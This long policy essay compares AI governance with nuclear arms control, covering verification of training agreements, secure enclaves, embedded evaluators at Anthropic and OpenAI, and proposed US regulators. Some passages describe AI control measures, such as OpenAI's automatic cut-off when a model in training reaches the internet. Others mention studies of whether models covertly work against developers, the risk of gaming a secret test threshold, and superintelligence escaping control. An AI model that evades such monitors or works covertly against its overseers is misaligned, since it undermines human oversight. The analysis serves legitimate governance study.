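There is a good case for letting developers revise their thresholds. They wrote the first ones before they had seen the capabilities in question, and some of the tests turned out to measure the wrong thing. A company that kept to a bad test could delay a harmless model or, worse, release a dangerous one because it had passed. Anthropic also reasonably argues that a pause by one careful developer might only let a less careful one take the lead. But these arguments mostly support correcting the "if", the threshold that triggers a commitment. They give less support to a company that changes the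 "then", the action it committed to, on its own authority, particularly when a model is close to the threshold.

California's SB 53 has made frameworks slightly harder to revise. A large developer that materially changes its published framework must release the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't require the justification to be sound. OpenAI has written a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce some of the best-known thresholds.

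On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The rule would reverse the usual order, because training would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing.

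OpenAI already has one mechanism that works this way, much closer to Bostrom's tripwire than to the one in Berlin. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts the security team and stops the job. A central "Control Room" can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. If the Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. OpenAI's managers could still remove the mechanism, but an engineer can't bypass it by arguing that a particular alarm is probably false.

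## Verification and secure enclaves

OpenAI can test whether its Control Room cuts off a model within 35 seconds, but a regulator or rival government would need a way to confirm this independently. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* defines verification as confirming "whether actors are complying with agreed-upon rules or obligations". The word sounds nuclear because arms-control treaties made it famous, but engineers also use it for ordinary product testing, which is most of the checking in AI documents so far.

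### Inspections, treaties and product tests

IAEA inspectors check civilian activity inside a state, whereas Washington and Moscow checked each other's weapons. A Stimson Center essay uses the motto "trust but verify" for US-Soviet arms control and "never trust, just verify" for IAEA inspections. The mottoes seem reversed, since the United States trusted the Soviet Union far less than the IAEA trusted Belgium. One explanation is that a superpower could also check with its own satellites, while an inspector has only the access that an agreement provides.

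For engineers, verification means testing a product against its specification. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk uses the word this way, in the phrase "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. The teams testing GPT-5 examined, among other things, how well it could deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Unlike most governments under inspection, OpenAI invites these testers and usually wants them to find faults.

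| Text | What someone would check | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers' safety tests, through reports to the government | Product test |
| Beijing statement on red lines (March 2024) | Each country's rules for developers, through international audits | Inspection inside states |
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | The risks of a company's own models | Product test |
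| EU AI Act (August 2024) | Whether AI products and models meet the law | Product test, though the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself |
| Chip Security Act (bill, May 2025) | Whether exported chips are where they should be | Inspection, mostly by the companies |
| President Trump's UN proposal (September 2025) | Whether states are keeping the Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty check, with AI as the tool |
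| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Frontier models before release, if the developer agrees | Product test |
| US-China dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Nothing | None |

Unlike the other proposals, President Trump's would use AI to check for biological weapons. On 23 September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The speech gave no details. The convention has no inspectorate because negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Software could search satellite images, trade records and scientific papers for signs of a weapons programme, but the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen, so people would still have to inspect sites in person.

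The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China includes no verification. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, American officials proposed the agreement when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, before President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. The American account of the summit lists a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Neither measure restricts what the two countries can develop, so inspectors would have no commitments to check. An incident channel can still be useful, but its value depends on each government's willingness to report its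 own embarrassing incidents, and neither can tell when the other has withheld one.

### Five ways to check a training agreement

A real limit on AI would require more than a direct line of communication. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes as a test case an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare these with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. The agreement is deliberately modest, since it gives each side warning of what the other is doing without capping what either may build. Even so, no single method could verify compliance with it.

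| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inspection | That declared chips are present and nobody has tampered with them | What undeclared chips are doing |
| Data-centre monitoring | That a large site exists and roughly how much power it uses | What the site is computing |
| Records of training runs | That a declared run went as the developer described | Whether the finished model is dangerous |
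| Interviews | Plans, and practices that left no record | Whether the witness feels free to speak |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret programmes | Proof that an agency can share without exposing its source |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how verification has worked in treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest system of each type has had no known major failure and detected the few known serious attempts at cheating, though weaker predecessors missed major violations. The strongest systems' record is encouraging, but undetected violations cannot be counted, and detection does not always save a treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed five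 years later.

Data centres are the easiest part to watch. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment. But the building looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' queries. A power meter might help, because training makes thousands of chips start and pause together, but an operator can smooth out the pattern by giving idle chips meaningless work.

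Inspectors need records to learn what the chips have computed. Baker draws on a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights it holds. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, including the data, the program and copies of the model at successive stages. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each one. They can also rerun a short stretch of training to check that it leads from one saved copy to the next.

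Random sampling lets an inspector check only a small share of a developer's chips. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1% of them for an undeclared run. An inspector who examines 300 chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.99^300). The sample would barely need to grow if the developer had a million chips and used the same percentage. If the secret run used only 0.1% of the 100,000 chips, the inspector would need to examine about 3,000, but a run on 100 chips could not produce a leading model in any useful time. The calculation assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that the developer has declared every chip. A competent cheat would forge fingerprints or hide chips rather than rely on the sample missing the run.

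Interviews can fill some of the gaps in the records. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks in 2025, at Anthropic's request, it used internal documents, written answers and conversations with key employees. When UN inspectors wanted to question Iraqi scientists in private in 2002 and 2003, many of the scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, which made it hard to know what they would have said alone.

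Finding undeclared sites depends mainly on espionage and satellite imagery. Baker notes that the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear plants, and a hidden data centre would pose the same problem. These agencies can be badly wrong, as the American ones were about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and an international body that depends on a few governments for leads will have trouble appearing impartial.

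Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than ones that states overcame in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, so states could conceivably disclose the locations of data centres. Rough estimates put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. But the conclusion depends on substantial preparation. Someone has to develop methods that are secure, affordable and protective of secrets, and governments have to start with a limited system that they can extend later. Baker also assumes that ordinary consumer chips cannot be used to evade the rules, and expects states to tolerate less intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. That expectation may be out of date, given how many leaders now call for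 control of frontier models.

In 2025 Baker and four colleagues returned to the subject and described six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Some use security features built into the chips, others use separate devices attached to them, and the rest depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The methods overlap deliberately, so that inspectors can rely on another if one fails. Much of the equipment did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined attacker.

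Some items on such lists enforce limits rather than verify compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish enforcement, such as a chip that blocks computation beyond a fixed amount, from verification, which means examining logs and supply chains afterwards. They compare enforcement to an employer withholding tax from wages, and verification to auditors checking the accounts later. The distinction would matter in negotiations, because a government might let a rival read its logs but still refuse to buy chips that the rival can switch off.

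Military AI would be even harder to verify. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a scheme that would track how much computation each participating country devotes to military AI and provide some shared access to weights, code, training data and logs. If an army rented ordinary commercial data centres, its computation would be difficult to count without monitoring everyone else who rents them.

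### What a secure enclave can prove

Developers want above all to keep their weights and training data from rivals, so they will probably refuse inspectors access to them. A Lawfare article describes an alternative in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shares only the result, while the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. A secure enclave is one way to do this.

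Suppose a Chinese inspector wants to confirm that an American company has run an agreed safety test on a secret model. The company's processor sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it so that neither the operating system nor the data centre's staff can read it. The processor then calculates a hash of the test program. This is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code.

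The processor then produces a signed statement called an attestation. It contains the fingerprint and a random number that the inspector just supplied, so the company cannot reuse an old statement. The processor signs it with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both governments approved. If both checks pass, the inspector can accept the test score without having seen the model.

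The statement shows which program ran, but not whether the program was a good test. It also does not stop the company from testing a harmless model and selling a different one. To prevent that, the enclave would have to fingerprint the weights too, and the inspector would need to see the same fingerprint wherever the company used the model. An enclave on one machine also provides no information about other machines.

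This vocabulary comes from computing, not nuclear control. An enclave was originally a territory surrounded by someone else's, and computer engineers borrowed the word for protected memory. Apple used "Secure Enclave" in 2013 for the part of the iPhone that protects fingerprint data, and Intel added what it called "enclaves" to its processors in 2015. Nvidia's H100 extended similar protection to AI chips.

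AI policy texts have mostly kept the computing sense of "secure enclave". President Biden's 2023 order listed "secure enclaves" among privacy-enhancing technologies, alongside tools such as differential privacy, which adds noise to data to hide individuals. The EU's Code of Practice includes confidential computing, the general name for the technique, among its measures against the theft of model weights. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "high-security" data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, where security depends on guarded buildings as much as on chips. In American industrial policy, "Secure Enclave" is a programme that awarded Intel up to $3 billion in 2024 to make chips for the government in trusted factories. All four are about protecting information or production from outsiders. Researchers have proposed using enclaves to reassure a rival, but no government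 has adopted the idea.

### A green light for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors worked on the same problem before processors had enclaves. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia considered letting the IAEA confirm that plutonium from their dismantled warheads never went back into weapons. Some of the plutonium was still in the shape of bomb parts, and an ordinary radiation measurement could have revealed secrets of their design. From 1996 to 2002, the two countries and the agency looked for a solution through the Trilateral Initiative.

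They settled on an "information barrier". Detectors would measure a sealed container inside a shielded enclosure, and a simple computer would compare the readings with agreed attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a minimum amount. The inspectors would see only a green or red light for each attribute, and the readings would stay inside the enclosure.

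A secure enclave serves much the same purpose as the equipment designed for nuclear inspections. Each examines something secret and reveals only the answer to a question the parties have agreed in advance. Each also has to satisfy both an owner who worries that it will leak secrets and an inspector who worries that the owner has rigged it. Nuclear specialists tried to address both worries by making the equipment simple enough for each side to take apart. One method is to build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to dismantle.

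A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for an inspector to verify by taking it apart, so the inspector has to trust the manufacturer. For China, that would usually mean trusting an American company. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in one of its chips; Nvidia denied that there were any. American inspectors, meanwhile, would have to rely on a chip in a Chinese building. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to break the enclaves on current Intel and AMD server processors and extract keys for signing attestations.

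The attack requires physical access to the machine, which manufacturers generally exclude from their security guarantees. A bank that rents a server can accept this risk because the cloud company has a reputation to lose. Under a treaty, however, the party with physical access is the one whose compliance is in question. Some 2025 designs therefore put the AI chip inside a tamper-evident enclosure, which inspectors would presumably have to visit and examine. An enclave meant to replace human inspectors would thus depend on seals and site visits, which the IAEA already uses.

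### Evaluators inside the companies

People can also act as an information barrier, if a company lets evaluators study its secrets and publish only their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Tests of a finished model could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company long before release, and the risk then depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which outside testers never see.

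In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access", and compared the evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

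METR published two reports on 5 November. For the larger one, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

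Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible because evidence of how AI speeds up research could also help a competitor speed up its own. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

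The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that these freedoms are useful. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It publicly disputed Anthropic's reading of its own threshold, using more internal information than outsiders had ever had for such a dispute.

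The comparison with banks overstates METR's authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to change its practices. But METR can publish, whereas American bank examiners' reports are confidential by law. The US nuclear regulator, which has kept resident inspectors at power reactors since the 1970s, would have been a closer precedent for stationing people on site, though its inspectors, like bank examiners, have legal authority.

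OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more limited programme, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as a pilot with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study of its monitors is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
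| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training by analysing the inside of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. "Attest" is also the word used for enclaves, but here the party under examination signs the statement. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. Apollo Research's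 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that OpenAI approves the staff members and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish anything about it, even though Apollo gives such models as a main reason for embedding evaluators. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as well as to management.

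Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the pilot falls short of that pledge. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies arranged these assessments voluntarily, though they had also promised outside evaluation in the White House accord of September 2026.

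### Seven inspections or three

Governments have to decide how much doubt to accept, because evaluators and enclaves cannot settle that question. In early 1963, Daley recalls, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Moscow offered three. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a seismologist's calculation; both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to live with and how much spying to risk. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

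Daley thinks AI will make this kind of problem worse because the usual difficulties reinforce one another. Access that reassures an inspector also exposes secrets. Better AI analysis would help inspectors catch cheating, but it would also let them infer more from what they saw, so the owner would have reason to show them less. The same applies to President Trump's proposal, because an AI system that was better at finding hidden weapons work in a country's biological data could also uncover more of that country's commercial and medical secrets.

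A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival warning, and no verification instrument can change that. Daley's scheme assumes that both sides expect the race to continue and fear surprise more than they value secrecy, but he does not claim to have shown this.

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", and nuclear history supports this. The 1972 SALT agreement barred both superpowers from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile much larger than the one it replaced, which angered many Americans but was hard to call a violation. The term "training run" could cause the same problem, because two honest governments could count the same computation and get very different totals.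 A developer might train a model in stages several months apart, or have one model write the training material for another. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating answers, which can look like ordinary service to customers.

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, argues in an essay calling for AI treaties that nuclear agreements were impossible until someone built the means to check them, and that AI is now in the same position. This is partly right. The SALT agreements depended on satellites that could count missile silos, and no American president would have signed them on trust. But the Trilateral Initiative doesn't fit the argument well. By 2002 its participants had a technical approach and a draft legal agreement, and they declared the work complete, but neither the American nor the Russian government ever put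 any plutonium under the system.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that an agreement is only as strong as its verification, and look for ways to measure how intensive that verification is. Their comparison could stop writers on AI policy from treating a yearly declaration and a surprise inspection as equivalent. The principle seems too strong, since the promise to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands may well last even though it is unverified.

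Even so, Panda and McKeon, who think politics has been the bigger obstacle, want the technical work to start now, while an agreement still looks unlikely. One nuclear precedent supports them. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988, a team from each country used its own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. Two years later the governments had a detailed protocol for checking the limit, and the US Senate approved the treaty.

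In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could begin by each training a small, harmless model that neither government is trying to hide. They could then exchange the records and see whether they agreed on how much computation each side had used.

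## State control over building and releasing AI

American and Chinese engineers could exchange training records only if the companies that hold them agreed or were forced to. Nuclear negotiators seldom had this problem, because their own governments owned the missiles and warheads they discussed. Private companies own the leading American AI models, so the US government cannot promise a rival much about AI until it has some power over those companies.

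The usual term "state control" covers at least six different powers over building and releasing AI, and a government can have any one without the others.

| Power | US nuclear practice | Nearest US equivalent for AI | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | From 1946 to 1954 the government owned nearly all plants that made fissionable material | A 2025 Senate bill under which officials would consider nationalisation | Not law |
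| Licensing | A company needs a licence to build and run a reactor | The MONITOR Act | Bill |
| Secrecy | Weapons data is secret whoever produces it | The same nuclear law, and a classified threshold for cyber abilities | In force |
| Mandatory testing | The regulator inspects reactors and can demand tests | The SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Blocking a release | The regulator can refuse or suspend a licence | Three proposals in Congress; export controls in the meantime | Officials used export controls in June 2026 |
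| Control of suppliers | Exporters of reactors and fuel need permission | Chip export rules, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | In force |

China and the European Union have broader legal powers over AI releases than the United States. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Chinese rule grew out of internet censorship and the European one out of product-safety law, so strong state control of AI does not have to be based on nuclear regulation. The United States has a more direct nuclear connection, because the agency that maintains its nuclear weapons also tests AI models.

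### The Energy Department

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation of civilian reactors. The weapons work and the national laboratories went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now maintains the American nuclear stockpile. An AI document that assigns work to this department is therefore using an existing nuclear institution rather than copying one.

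President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan and start building tools to test AI models for outputs that might pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. The order uses "nonproliferation" in its original sense, which is rare in AI policy. The concern was that a model might help somebody acquire a nuclear weapon, rather than that the model itself might spread.

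The order did not let the Energy Department demand a model from anyone, so its tests depended on the companies' consent. A separate section used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report the results of their own safety tests. The department's work outlasted the order, perhaps because NNSA already had a legal duty to prevent nuclear proliferation and at least one developer was willing to cooperate.

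In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part, and would have to hand over materials on request, including code, training data and model weights. Violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so it does more to require testing than to block releases.

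The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also goes further towards state ownership than most AI legislation. It would have the department advise Congress on how to prevent or manage a superintelligence that might escape human control, with nationalisation among the options. The department would only advise, but it already owns weapons plants and hires contractors to run them.

Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the department also builds AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* describes a platform that will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to produce "scientific foundation models" and run robotic laboratories. The research will range from biotechnology to nuclear fusion. Of the federal AI programmes covered here, the mission comes closest to state ownership, because the government owns the machines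 and much of the data. The mission does not extend to commercial models, and officials want private companies as partners.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would therefore have the Energy Department both promote a technology and regulate it, the combination that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The White House says the Genesis Mission is meant to help the United States "win and stay ahead in the AI race", and a department with that goal would have an interest in finding that American models were safe. The department is also a customer of OpenAI, which agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists whose work includes nuclear weapons. The senators still had good reasons to choose this department, since few other civilian agencies have comparable computers and none has as many people cleared to see nuclear weapons design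 information.

### Data that is secret from the start

Restricted Data is secret until the government declassifies it, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law as written applies even to a physicist who works out a weapon design alone from library books, and by the same reading it could apply to a chatbot's answer.

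Courts have hardly tested this reading. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the principle. The government could in theory seek a similar order against a company whose model gave out nuclear weapon designs. It would then be using nuclear law itself to control the release of AI, which it has never done.

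The law has a more immediate effect on testing. If a company wants to test whether its model can correct a flaw in a bomb design, the person who writes the question and the person who knows the right answer both need a government clearance, because the test depends on real weapons knowledge. If the model answers correctly, the transcript may be Restricted Data, which the company cannot lawfully keep on an ordinary server. An official who confirms the answer to an uncleared engineer reveals a secret, so the company may learn only whether there is cause for concern. This limited result resembles the green or red light that inspectors would have seen in the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium measurements.

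In biology, a company can hire virologists and write test questions from published research. Because some nuclear weapons information is classified, the "N" in CBRN is the one hazard that only a state can test fully, and in practice that state needs its own weapons programme. A Canadian developer such as Cohere would have to ask an ally of Canada for help. Companies can still test the unclassified parts of the subject, such as reactor physics or the history of smuggling networks, and these tests are useful because material is a bigger obstacle than design for most would-be bomb makers.

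### A filter built with the bomb makers

NNSA specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had also developed a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

When they designed the classifier, NNSA could not give Anthropic weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy, and kept its secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's engineers to read it. The engineers used the list to build the classifier, then tested the classifier on a few hundred invented prompts.

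Anthropic reported about 96% accuracy in these preliminary tests. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the two figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in all, about 75 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4% even though the classifier flagged none of them.

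Real users are a much harder test because almost all of them are harmless. Suppose 100,000 people ask about nuclear subjects and ten of them are dangerous. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with nine or ten dangerous ones. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it saw false alarms, some from people discussing news from the Middle East, and cleared them by further reviewing related conversations. People hiding their purpose may also write less obvious prompts than the invented ones.

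Anthropic announced the project as "nuclear safeguards for AI", meaning a classifier that filters use by its own customers, not safeguards of the IAEA's kind. The state supplied knowledge that the company could not lawfully have obtained elsewhere, but did not order it to build or use the classifier.

### Voluntary access and a secret threshold

By June 2026, officials were more worried about cyberattacks than about AI models giving nuclear advice. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) connects Executive Order 14409 with Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Energy Department no named role.

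The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for designating a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks, decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

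The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. According to Defense One, the period was 90 days in an earlier version, which the administration dropped two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation.

The order's threshold for AI models is secret, whereas the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is public. There are sensible reasons for secrecy. Publishing the test would show hostile governments what the NSA considers possible, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents companies from working out whether their models qualify, and outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies alike. The order uses no nuclear term for this arrangement, but a secret test run by a security agency is closer to the treatment of nuclear weapons data than to the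 licensing of reactors.

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read to "authorize" a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. This is narrower than the ban on agency licensing that Defense One reports, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the government used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore has to consider that the same government can still restrict it under other laws.

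The difference between voluntary and compulsory review had narrowed further by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In their view, a law requiring approval before each release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the United States now has something like licensing without the published standards, hearings or right of appeal that normally come with a licence.

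### Three proposals for a regulator

Three proposals from members of Congress would give this power a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who tests | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |
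| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

All three proposals are recent. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released the discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced his bill the next day. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

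Such legislation uses nuclear words mainly to describe the harm AI could cause. The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures and the same four kinds of weapon as California's SB 53. A 2024 Senate bill, S. 5616, cites warnings from senior Energy Department officials that AI could help people develop these weapons. Neither passage directs the government to treat AI models like nuclear reactors.

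Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model in that July version by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. The version also used licences, but for the checkers, which PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* describes as "licensed independent verifiers". It also describes an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Approved private checkers are more familiar from financial auditing than from nuclear regulation, where regulators generally send their own inspectors.

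The MONITOR Act is closest to nuclear licensing in form. Under the system Congress created in 1954, a company needed permission before building a reactor and again before loading fuel. Schiff's bill requires approval only for release, which corresponds to the second permission. A developer could presumably train a dangerous model and use it internally before the regulator had to decide anything.

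The SAFE AI Act addresses that gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well. They would have more authority than the METR staff now working at Anthropic and resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

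Similarly, a reactor licence sets the maximum power at which the operator may run the plant, and the operator has to apply to raise it. Reactor power is measured in megawatts, but AI capability has no agreed unit, so CAISI would have to choose a set of tests, and the companies would argue about whether a higher score was real progress. A limit on inputs, such as computation, would be easier to enforce but would not account for improvements in algorithms.

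The three AI proposals differ from nuclear law on the role of the states. Only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of American reactors; a state may refuse a new plant on economic grounds but may not write its own safety rules. None of the AI proposals would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". The nuclear arrangement gave companies one set of rules. AI developers would like the same, but California and New York would then lose the laws they already have.

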